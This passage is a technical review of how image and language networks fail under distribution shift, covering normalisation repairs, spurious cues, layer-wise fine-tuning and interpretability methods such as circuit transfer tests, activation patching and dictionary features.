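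Schneider and colleagues also reach a more modest and better supported conclusion. Updating only the means and variances raises accuracy on corrupted pictures, so at least some of the features that the network relies on must still be present in them. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets almost entirely wrong, the same update left the error rate above 99%. They suspect that the problem there is with the features themselves.

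The update also works only when many pictures share the same shift, because one set of averages cannot fit both fog and pixel noise. When the researchers shuffled all the kinds and strengths of corruption together, the update lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes the same kind of repair in terms of style and content. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are (1, 1, 1, 5), and a change of lighting halves them and adds 2, giving (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5). Normalising each set with its own mean and standard deviation turns both into (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). This removes the mean and spread, which reflect style, and keeps the pattern of where the feature occurs, which is closer to content. The separation is imperfect because a channel's average can also reveal what is in a picture. A zebra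 raises the average of a channel that detects stripes, so removing that average would discard a useful clue. Batch normalisation limits this loss by averaging over many pictures, so it mainly removes what they have in common.

Transformers usually use layer normalisation instead, which calculates the mean and variance from each input's own activations. It has no stored averages to go out of date, but it has learned multipliers and constants. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that when only these learned numbers are trained on new data, they change in proportion to the shift in the inputs. This is weak evidence that normalisation was at fault, because with every other weight frozen, any adaptation has to appear in these numbers.

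Adjusting the normalisation layers sometimes achieves little. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. In three of four comparisons on shifted data, further training of only the normalisation and output layers (0.05% of the weights) worked worse than starting again with a randomly initialised network. In the fourth, it worked equally well. Normalisation does not protect a network from a shrinking signal either. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

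### The balance between cues

A network may also detect the right feature clearly but give more weight to a misleading one. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured against land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. Networks that learn to use the background do badly on the other combinations, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

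Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 normally, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of each combination of label and spurious feature. The last layer only takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. The network became less accurate on common combinations, and its average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

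Another experiment removes much of the doubt that retraining alone leaves about whether the original network used the birds at all. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and left the network unchanged, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. In a network trained without any mismatched pictures, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. So information about the bird already affected the output and was enough to classify the bird, but the background usually outweighed that information.

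They also report that a network's scores for a whole picture are approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Network A adds its cues this way, but Network B scores 1 for a cat's shape with no texture, 0 for a dog's texture with no shape, and −0.4 for the two together, where adding would give 1. The approximate sum is therefore better evidence that the errors on Waterbirds come from the ordinary computation than the repair is.

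The shift changes how often the cues agree, and last-layer weights that worked well when they nearly always did become a liability.

Some failures come from layers before the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues made images by placing an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) above or below a harder one that determined the right answer. When the easy picture predicted the answer perfectly in training, the networks got 0% on at least one mismatched combination. Retraining the last layer could recover the harder cue if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but worked much less well if the network had to tell a car from a truck. The researchers also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture. When the two conflicted, the original network used shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled texture raised this to 34.0%, compared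 with 81.4% for a network trained on such pictures from the start. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the network remains susceptible to misleading cues.

Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that the second stage of training was beneficial in itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, a process in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly identical features. They found no strong evidence that it occurs in these networks, even after more than three times the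 usual amount of training. They then varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Retraining improved accuracy significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original data. The resulting accuracy was very close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance, which fits the view that the earlier layers had already learned the useful features.

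For other kinds of shift, the last layer may be the wrong place to look for those features. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fits linear classifiers, known as probes, to the activations at each layer of a pretrained vision transformer. The stronger the shift from the pretraining data, the worse the final layers did compared with the intermediate ones. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the final layers did well on pictures of flowers, while the intermediate ones became more useful on pictures with speckle noise. Both works describe a feature that the network computes midway and then makes harder to read, so reweighting the last layer would recover less of it. However, the flowers-to-noise ranking is based on accuracy after further training (about 99% for flowers and 90% for speckle noise), so it may partly reflect how hard each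 task is.

### Comparing single units

Researchers can look for these changes without retraining the network. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that records which pictures activate each unit most strongly in familiar data and in shifted data. The tool also gives an activation ratio, which is the unit's highest activation on the shifted data divided by its highest on the familiar data.

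In one test, a small network was trained on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit. When the test digits had new, arbitrary colours, the activation of a unit that responded to dark yellow reached only 23.4% of its former maximum. When the familiar colours were reassigned to different digits, another colour unit reached 91%, but for the wrong digits. The first result looks like the shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues describe. The second is a cue problem, which a measure of signal size alone would miss, because the unit still works as before but its activation is no longer a good guide to the answer.

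The tool can also suggest that a failure comes from the data rather than the network. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 did about 10% worse on CIFAR-10.2, a dataset collected in a similar way. Its units responded to almost the same things in both datasets, and Sarkar and colleagues found that many of the images it got wrong were mislabelled or unusually difficult.

Their score for misleading features, however, can't detect a complete reversal in what a unit responds to. For each unit, they rank the categories by average activation in each dataset, calculate the correlation ρ between the two rankings, and take 1 − |ρ|. If a texture unit switches completely from cats to dogs, ρ is −1 and the score is 0, the same as if nothing had changed. The comparison also shows only which units were active. Testing whether they caused the error would require an intervention such as ablation.

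### Repairs at different layers

If different shifts upset different parts of a network, finding the best part to repair might show what went wrong. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested such repairs by training already trained networks a little more (fine-tuning) on a small amount of labelled data from the new distribution. In each run they updated only one block of layers.

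The best block to fine-tune depended on the shift. For corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, tuning only the first block raised accuracy from 52.6% to 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for tuning every layer. A middle block worked best for new subtypes of familiar categories, such as different vegetables, and the last layer worked best for Waterbirds and the hair-colour task.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input x by weights B, and a corruption turns x into A·x, where A is a reversible transformation. Replacing B with B·A⁻¹ gives

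B·A⁻¹·(A·x) = B·x

so every later layer receives exactly what it did before. If instead the inputs stay the same and every right answer is multiplied by t, multiplying the last layer's weights by t is enough. Updating a single block can beat updating all of them because the new data are scarce, and a network with more freedom can overfit them and lose what it had learned. The advantage on corrupted pictures narrowed as the amount of new data grew.

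Small differences between layers may not be meaningful. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports results for all 35 ways of choosing three of one network's seven layer groups to correct. Accuracy on 10,000 test pictures varied by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. One combination that had earlier removed a net 22 errors removed only nine when the experiment was repeated under a standard procedure. This doesn't cast doubt on the larger gaps that Lee and colleagues found, but on one of their datasets, fine-tuning the best single block gave 93.2% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 92.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

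### What a successful repair proves

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the cause of the failure, because they had added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network. They then fine-tuned one part at a time. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Part fine-tuned | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
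|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

When any of the three blocks was damaged, fine-tuning that block worked best by a wide margin. When the last layer was damaged, fine-tuning the third block worked just as well as fine-tuning the last layer, evidently because the third block could learn to produce features that suited the damaged layer. Fine-tuning one part of a network can therefore repair a fault in another.

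A repair can even succeed when nothing inside the network has gone wrong. In another of their tests, a pure concept shift like the newspaper case, the researchers kept the CIFAR-10 pictures and reversed the class numbers, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. Accuracy fell to zero, and fine-tuning one part of the network brought it back to 93.8%. Added modules can also compensate for a shift. In the work on physical equations, one network kept all its original weights frozen and gained modules that added 5% more weights. Its error on new shapes was 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 of full fine-tuning.

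Repairs that add less to a network give better evidence of what it could already compute. Fine-tuning uses new labels and can add computations the network lacked. Recalculating means and variances uses no labels and changes no weights, so any correct answers it restores must come from computations the network already had. Replacing backgrounds with grey doesn't change the network at all.

But even these repairs don't show which computation produced the original errors. A badly normalised activation could switch on units that were inactive throughout training, and updating the averages would switch them off again. Last-layer retraining on balanced data has the same limitation. It could correct network A by reducing the weight on texture and network B by setting the weights on its two extra units to zero, so its success wouldn't show which kind of network it had corrected.

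## Tests for a shared computation

To find out which computation produced a wrong answer, researchers intervene on the network as it processes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and check whether the same parts perform the same function in both cases. Most of these methods come from research on language models.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to find one, which starts by representing the network as a graph. Each node is a component, such as an attention head or a block of ordinary layers, and each edge is a direct connection from one component to another. The graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and that of a model with eight billion weights has about a million.

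The next step is to score each edge by how much the output depends on it. The direct method is to replace what the edge carries, run the network again and measure the change. This takes one run per edge, so for larger models researchers usually estimate the change from the slope of the output with respect to the activation. The estimate can fail where the response isn't linear. For example, a ReLU unit that is off has a slope of zero, even though a large enough change in its input would turn it on. A refinement based on integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the original activation and its replacement. For one task in a seven-billion-parameter model, circuits from the simple estimate recovered 25% of the model's behaviour, compared with 80% for circuits from the refined estimate.

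Finally, the researcher averages each edge's score over a dataset's inputs, ranks the edges and keeps the smallest set of top edges that reproduces enough of the behaviour, generally at least 80%. Another method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time when doing so barely changes the output.

Rai and colleagues search for circuits only on tasks that a model solves reasonably well, because a circuit for unreliable behaviour would mean little. Their comparisons therefore mostly concern correct answers.

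### Faithfulness and the transfer test

Faithfulness measures how much of the network's behaviour a circuit recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

m is a measure of behaviour, usually the network's score for the right word minus its score for a wrong one. G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and "empty" is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network has f = 1, and one that matches the empty network has f = 0. f can also be above 1 or below 0.

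In a transfer test, the researcher finds one circuit on each of two kinds of input, then runs both circuits on just one of those kinds, the target inputs. Suppose the target inputs are unfamiliar and the results are as follows.

| What runs on the target inputs | m | f |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 3 | 1 |
| Circuit found on the target inputs | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Circuit found on other inputs | 0.2 | 0.30 |
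| Empty network | −1 | 0 |

The circuit from other inputs has f = (0.2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.30, which is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 lower than f for the target inputs' own circuit. Both circuits are evaluated on the same inputs, so they share the same full and empty scores, and a difference in those scores can't cause the gap.

The formula becomes unstable when the full and empty networks score almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero. Rai and colleagues excluded one dataset because resampling its test prompts could shift f by about 1.2.

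The researcher then repeats the test in the other direction. If both circuits work on both kinds of input, the simplest explanation is a shared mechanism. If neither works on the other's inputs, the network probably uses a different mechanism for each kind. If only one works on the other's inputs, the result is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

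The cat-and-dog networks show why one-way transfer matters. Let m be the score in favour of the label that the network gives, and let ablation set a term to zero. For a cat-shaped animal with dog's fur, both networks favour "dog" by 0.4. In network B, a search on the training pictures finds only the shape connection, which favours "cat" by 1, so f = −1/0.4 = −2.5. In network A, texture supplies only 70% of the training score, so a search that requires 80% has to keep both the shape and texture terms. Those terms make up the whole network, so f = 1 on the mixed animals too.

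The test therefore separates A from B. But B's circuit for the mixed animals must include both the shape connection and the extra units to match the network's score, and this circuit also works on the training pictures. So a separate mechanism that acts on top of the old one produces circuits that transfer in only one direction. Rai and colleagues treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms, and B would not meet that standard.

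High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit using an equal mix of simple sums and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found from sums alone scored 0.92 on sums and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums and 0.60 on boxes. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the sums circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. So a circuit found from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could explain both kinds well even if the network processed them differently.

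### Edge overlap

Researchers also compare circuits by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have a similarity of 50/150, or about 0.33.

The similarity between two circuits should be compared with both the similarity expected by chance and the similarity between circuits found on the same kind of input. Two random selections of 5% of a network's edges share about 0.25% of all edges and together cover 9.75%, which gives a similarity of 0.026. Rai and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.580 between circuits from two separate halves of the same dataset. So a similarity of 0.5 between circuits for familiar and unfamiliar inputs is only slightly below what the same kind of input produces.

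Measuring overlap also gives every edge equal weight. Two circuits can share most of their edges but give opposite answers because of a single edge that differs, or share few edges and still compute the same thing. A transfer test is more informative because it measures what the circuits do.

### Ablation as a lesion test

Ablating a network's components can serve as Lyons's lesion test. The clearest evidence that two abilities don't share an algorithm is that removing some components destroys only the first ability and removing others destroys only the second.

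*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of the test, activation patching, which uses three runs. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupt run uses a version without the information that the task requires. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of these but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other. Putting the corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

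An ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation varies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Replacing it with zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive, which may cause errors. Replacing it with 5 removes its variation but keeps its constant contribution. Replacing it with the unit's activation on another input removes only what differs between the two inputs. If both inputs are blurry images, a unit that responds to blur will have nearly the same activation on each, so swapping the values will have little effect and the unit will look irrelevant.

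Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a dependence in a task where language models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Some edges appeared only in circuits for words of one frequency range, such as rare words. When the researchers filled ablated positions with activations from another input, these edges raised accuracy on their own range by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on other ranges. The difference was at most 1.2 points when they used zeros instead, and it was not statistically significant when they used mean activations. But zeros reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which left little room for a difference.

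### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute, and the network could use the same edges for different steps on different inputs. An interchange intervention copies an activation from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). If the activation stands for some quantity, the output should change as though only that quantity had changed.

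This test is based on causal abstraction, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses to compare a network with a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if every intervention on a matched part has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

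Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One possible algorithm is

P = X + Y

output = P + Z

Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 6. In the source run, P is 5 + 1 = 6. If the researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds P into the base run, the algorithm predicts an output of 6 + 4 = 10. The normal outputs are 9 for the base and 12 for the source, so an output of 10 is good evidence that the activation holds P. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions that produce the predicted output.

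A network can spread a quantity over many units, so distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activations, each a weighted combination of units, and swaps only the values along those directions. An automatic procedure adjusts the directions until the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

To test for a shared computation, the researcher exchanges activations between inputs of the same kind and between inputs of different kinds. If both sorts of exchange succeed equally often, the activation plays the same role in both kinds of input. In network A, copying the texture term from an ordinary dog into a run on an ordinary cat changes the label to "dog", just as the term does in the mixed animals. In B, exchanging the extra units' activations between the two training pictures does nothing, because they are zero for both pictures. But copying u from the cat-shaped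 animal with dog's fur into a run on an ordinary cat changes the score from 1 to −0.4, which shows that u has a role that exchanges between the training pictures don't reveal.

The meaning of a successful transfer also depends on the layer. Activations just before the output may contain little except the answer, in which case copying them will transfer that answer whatever computation produced it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried every layer and found that exchanges in the three earliest layers never transferred the source's answer, so the method doesn't succeed automatically. In three of their five models, however, the success rate peaked at the last layer, where success is stronger evidence of a common format for answers than of a common way of reaching them.

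### Different algorithms for different inputs

A single algorithm may describe a network only partly. If 70% of interventions succeed, the algorithm could be roughly right for every input, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues address this by combining algorithms, with a rule that assigns each input to one of them. For example, a network might add X and Y first when X is small, add Y and Z first when X is medium, and add all three at once when X is large.

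With this freedom, a vague enough hypothesis always fits. One algorithm in their set specifies only that the network computes X + Y + Z. It passes every intervention but describes no intermediate step, so they call it the trivial model. They measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to algorithms other than this one, and search for the strongest combination at a given level of accuracy.

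The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small after further training it on two small tasks, addition and true-or-false logic. The logic task has only 64 possible inputs. In one set of algorithms for that task, no single algorithm covered more than 50% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, though each of its algorithms alone covered less than 50%. But when the researchers accepted 80% accuracy, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so the case for several algorithms depends on how much error one tolerates.

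These combinations are also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they appear. Each test looks at one layer, and the algorithms often describe different stages of the same calculation. If the network has already added X and Y at layer 7 for one input but not for another, it may be performing the same steps for both, but at different layers. The procedure also groups inputs according to which interventions succeed, and judges each algorithm only by exchanges within its own group. Conee and Feldman's objection to choosing a suitable type after the result is known applies here. A grouping would be more convincing if a property known in advance, such as rarity in training, predicted which group an input belonged to, and exchanges between groups then failed.

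### Backup components and rival circuits

Some networks compensate for damage, so ablating a component can understate its importance. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating important attention heads makes other heads contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect (cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues). Suppose a main head adds 4 to the right answer's score and a backup adds 1. If ablating the main head raises the backup's contribution to 4, the total falls only from 5 to 4, and the main head seems to contribute 1 instead of 4.

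Backup also complicates comparisons of mechanisms. Ablating the main head can activate a backup, so the ablated network may give the right answer through a mechanism that the intact network barely used. An unfamiliar input might also weaken the main head and activate the backup without any ablation. That would be a real change of mechanism, but a researcher would have to observe it in the intact network.

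Even without compensation, a network may have several routes that are each enough to produce the answer. A search that removes one edge at a time has to keep one of them, and a small difference in the inputs can determine which. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for very small networks that compute logical functions. They found many circuits without errors, many interpretations of the same circuit, and many algorithms that passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

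Finding a different circuit for unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because both circuits may be among several that would work equally well on either kind of input.

### Whole components or single connections

Suppose a search selects the edge from head 1 to head 2 but not the edges from head 1 to heads 3 and 4. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edge, while a source-level evaluation keeps all of head 1's outgoing edges because at least one of them is in the circuit.

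Evaluating a circuit at source level rather than edge level can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the edges common to all their copying circuits in each of five models. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, and the two levels differed by up to 0.85 within a single model. In a transfer test, a circuit could seem to handle unfamiliar inputs only because the evaluation kept connections that the search had left out.

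Edge-level tests also have limits. Bayat Makou and colleagues made one decision about each edge for all positions in a text, and treated each component as a unit. Their test could not distinguish two mechanisms that used the same edges at different positions, or different features within the same head.

### Measuring tools that fail under shift

A distribution shift can also make tools for describing activations less reliable. Many of these tools use a dictionary of directions, each ideally matching a recognisable feature, such as a reference to a nationality. A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from its training activations, then describes each new activation as a sum of a few of these directions.

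The problem arises when activations move into directions the dictionary covers poorly. Suppose a dictionary contains only the first of two axes. It reproduces an activation of (5, 0) exactly, but it reconstructs (3, 4), which has the same length, as (3, 0), losing 64% of the squared length. A researcher would see a weaker feature and a large unexplained remainder, and might conclude that the network had switched to a new mechanism, even if it was doing the same calculation as before.

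Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in a small network in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. As they gradually rotated and rescaled the spread of the network's inputs, the dictionary's directions fitted the activations less well, and the dictionary reproduced the activations less accurately. They then developed a correction that adjusts the directions using unlabelled activations from the new data but keeps the original rule for which features are active and how strongly.

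Correcting the dictionary can reverse the interpretation of its features. For a prompt that led GPT-2 Small to predict "American", the three features examined had a combined effect that favoured other words over nationality words by 0.55 with the original dictionary. With the corrected dictionary, the same features at the same strengths favoured nationality words by 1.39.

Their main tests on language models compare the original and adjusted dictionaries only on shifted data, so they show that adjustment helps there but not how much worse the shift had made the original dictionary. Better alignment alone wasn't enough in one test, where rotating the dictionary into perfect alignment reduced the measured effect of removing its top features from 0.74 to 0.44, and only a further adjustment raised it to 0.96. The corrected dictionary also can't add a feature that the old one lacked, because the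 rule for activating features stays fixed. A researcher who finds unfamiliar features under shift should first check how well the dictionary reproduces the activations, and then test the supposed mechanism directly on the network.

### Repeats, noise and a known positive

A sound comparison requires knowing how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed. Rai and colleagues estimate this noise floor for faithfulness by keeping a circuit fixed, drawing two random samples, with repeats allowed, from its 200 test prompts, and calculating f on each. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. Across their datasets, the median floor was 0.056 and the highest usable one was 0.219, so the shortfall of 0.65 in the example would be far above the floor. They count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the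 two datasets' floors.

This procedure accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. To measure variation in the search, researchers repeat the whole extraction on new inputs of the same kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits this way for each kind of input. In their largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Across their models, however, a circuit's accuracy on another extraction's test data averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own test data. Keeping only the edges that most extractions select gives a more stable circuit.

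Each circuit also has to work on its own inputs for its failure on other inputs to be informative. With the simple slope estimate, some of the circuits Rai and colleagues found did no better than the empty network on the kind of data they came from.

If a comparison finds no difference, a positive control can show whether the method could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, and a cue at the start of each prompt indicated which one applied. The copying rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and give the word that followed it. The memory rule was to ignore the rest of the prompt and give the word's partner from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not memory, while ablating the other blocks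 in the same layers did the reverse.

The researchers then ran their usual circuit search and transfer tests on these six networks. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

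The two mechanisms in this control are almost completely separate, so it is weaker evidence of whether the test would detect a small addition, such as the extra units in network B. For the copying task in the larger models, the researchers estimated that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

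## What circuit comparisons find when inputs vary

In 2026, two research groups compared circuits within the same language model as its inputs changed, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a prompt were and found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues varied the form of the prompt, and in more than two thirds of their comparisons, at least one of the two circuits failed on the other's inputs. The groups also used different standards for deciding that a circuit had failed to transfer.

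### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurred in it. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "river lamp coat stone river lamp", for example, the model should predict "coat". The actual prompts had 21 random words: five opening words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the five opening words again. The correct next word was the target word.

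The researchers divided the vocabulary into frequency ranges, with the most common words in each range about 3.5 times as common as the rarest. The main experiments used four ranges of 703 words each. All the words were in lower case and every range had the same mix of word lengths, so neither case nor length could explain a difference between circuits. A fifth set of prompts drew on all four ranges and used each word in proportion to its frequency in training. For each set, the researchers searched for a circuit three times in each of the five models, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

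The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest range of words needed 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common range. Circuits for the same range also shared slightly more edges than circuits for different ranges. The average Jaccard similarity in the largest model was 0.385 within a range and 0.366 between ranges. Repeating the search with new words from the same range therefore changed a circuit almost as much as switching to another range did.

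Most of this apparent specialisation disappeared when the researchers ran the circuits. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points less accurate on words from other ranges than on words from its own. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets were almost sufficient on their own. In the four larger models, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five sets and a full circuit.

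The threshold of three makes a large difference. Edges common to all five sets recovered 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Redundancy is a likely reason, because if two edges are equivalent and different searches keep different ones, requiring an edge to appear in every circuit discards both. The loss is hidden in source-level evaluation, which raises the accuracy of these common edges in the largest model by 85 percentage points.

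Another measure seems mostly to repeat the finding that whole circuits transfer. The researchers added the edges specific to one range to the edges common to all five sets, and compared the gain in accuracy on that range with the gain on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that range and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. But a gain of 75.6 points closes the whole gap between the common edges and a full circuit, and the researchers report elsewhere that edges found for only one range add almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include every edge outside the common set, many of which several ranges share.

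Exchanging activations gives evidence that doesn't depend on the circuit search. The researchers copied the activations at the final position from a prompt with words in one frequency range into a prompt with words in another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the source prompt's target in at least 94% of cases. Success rates for exchanges between ranges and within a range differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. These figures come from the layer where exchanges worked best, often the last one, so they may reflect only a shared format for answers.

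The same tests did find separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow a copying rule and a memory rule. The negative result for word frequency is therefore evidence against separate mechanisms, although it does not rule out effects of a percentage point or two.

### An effect of rarity on timing

Word frequency did change one part of the processing, the layer at which a prediction reached its final form. The researchers calculated what each model would predict if its output came directly from an intermediate layer. This prediction reached its final form between 61% and 72% of the way through the layers for common words, and between 78% and 90% for rare words. The delay, whose cause is unknown, grew with model size, from about 6% of the depth in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest.

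Lyons's theory can accommodate late predictions for rare words. The network may use the same algorithm for rare and common words but with different values of a general processing parameter, in which case his rule would count the runs as different processes. But a processing parameter has to affect processing, and a late prediction could be only a symptom of something else. To show that such a parameter exists, researchers would have to find the internal variable behind the delay and change it directly.

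### Subject and verb

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core tests on a grammatical task in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number was closer to the verb, as in "the keys near the cabinet". This produced another 75 circuits.

The main comparison used the three frequency ranges that the researchers could match for word length. Circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own range than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable in only one of the five models. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets again recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. The researchers did not exchange activations in this task, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than for copying.

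In the copying task, circuits for rarer words worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer ranges reached 92.1% on words from the two more common ranges, while circuits from the common ranges reached 71.7% on rarer words. In the grammatical task, the direction reversed in four of the five models, and the circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger. This suggests that the imbalance in the copying task came from circuit size, since a larger circuit can include most of a smaller one's edges and so perform the same function.

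### Changes to the form of a prompt

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks to study GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the indirect-object task, the prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is "Mary". The variants swapped the order of the names, used the passive, added a third person or an extra sentence, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. Its variants changed the number of objects, the position of the object in question, the punctuation and the labels on the boxes. The other two tasks were addition and completing repeated sequences.

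For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and another 200 to test it. They paired only variants of the same task that differed along one dimension, such as complexity or syntax, and left out models that did a task badly. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse on the target variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor. The table shows how many of the 136 pairs transferred.

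| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals mainly describe that task.

The seven cases in which circuits failed to transfer in both directions are the strongest evidence of distinct mechanisms. Three of them involve the same change, from names to "Person X" labels, in three different models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels had a faithfulness of 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

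Some of the other failures are marginal. When Qwen answered questions about the fourth of eight boxes, the circuit for the eighth box recovered 92% of the model's behaviour, which would usually count as a success. The fourth box's own circuit recovered 98%. The shortfall, 0.059 as a proportion, only just exceeded the noise floor of 0.053, and that floor doesn't allow for variation in the circuit search.

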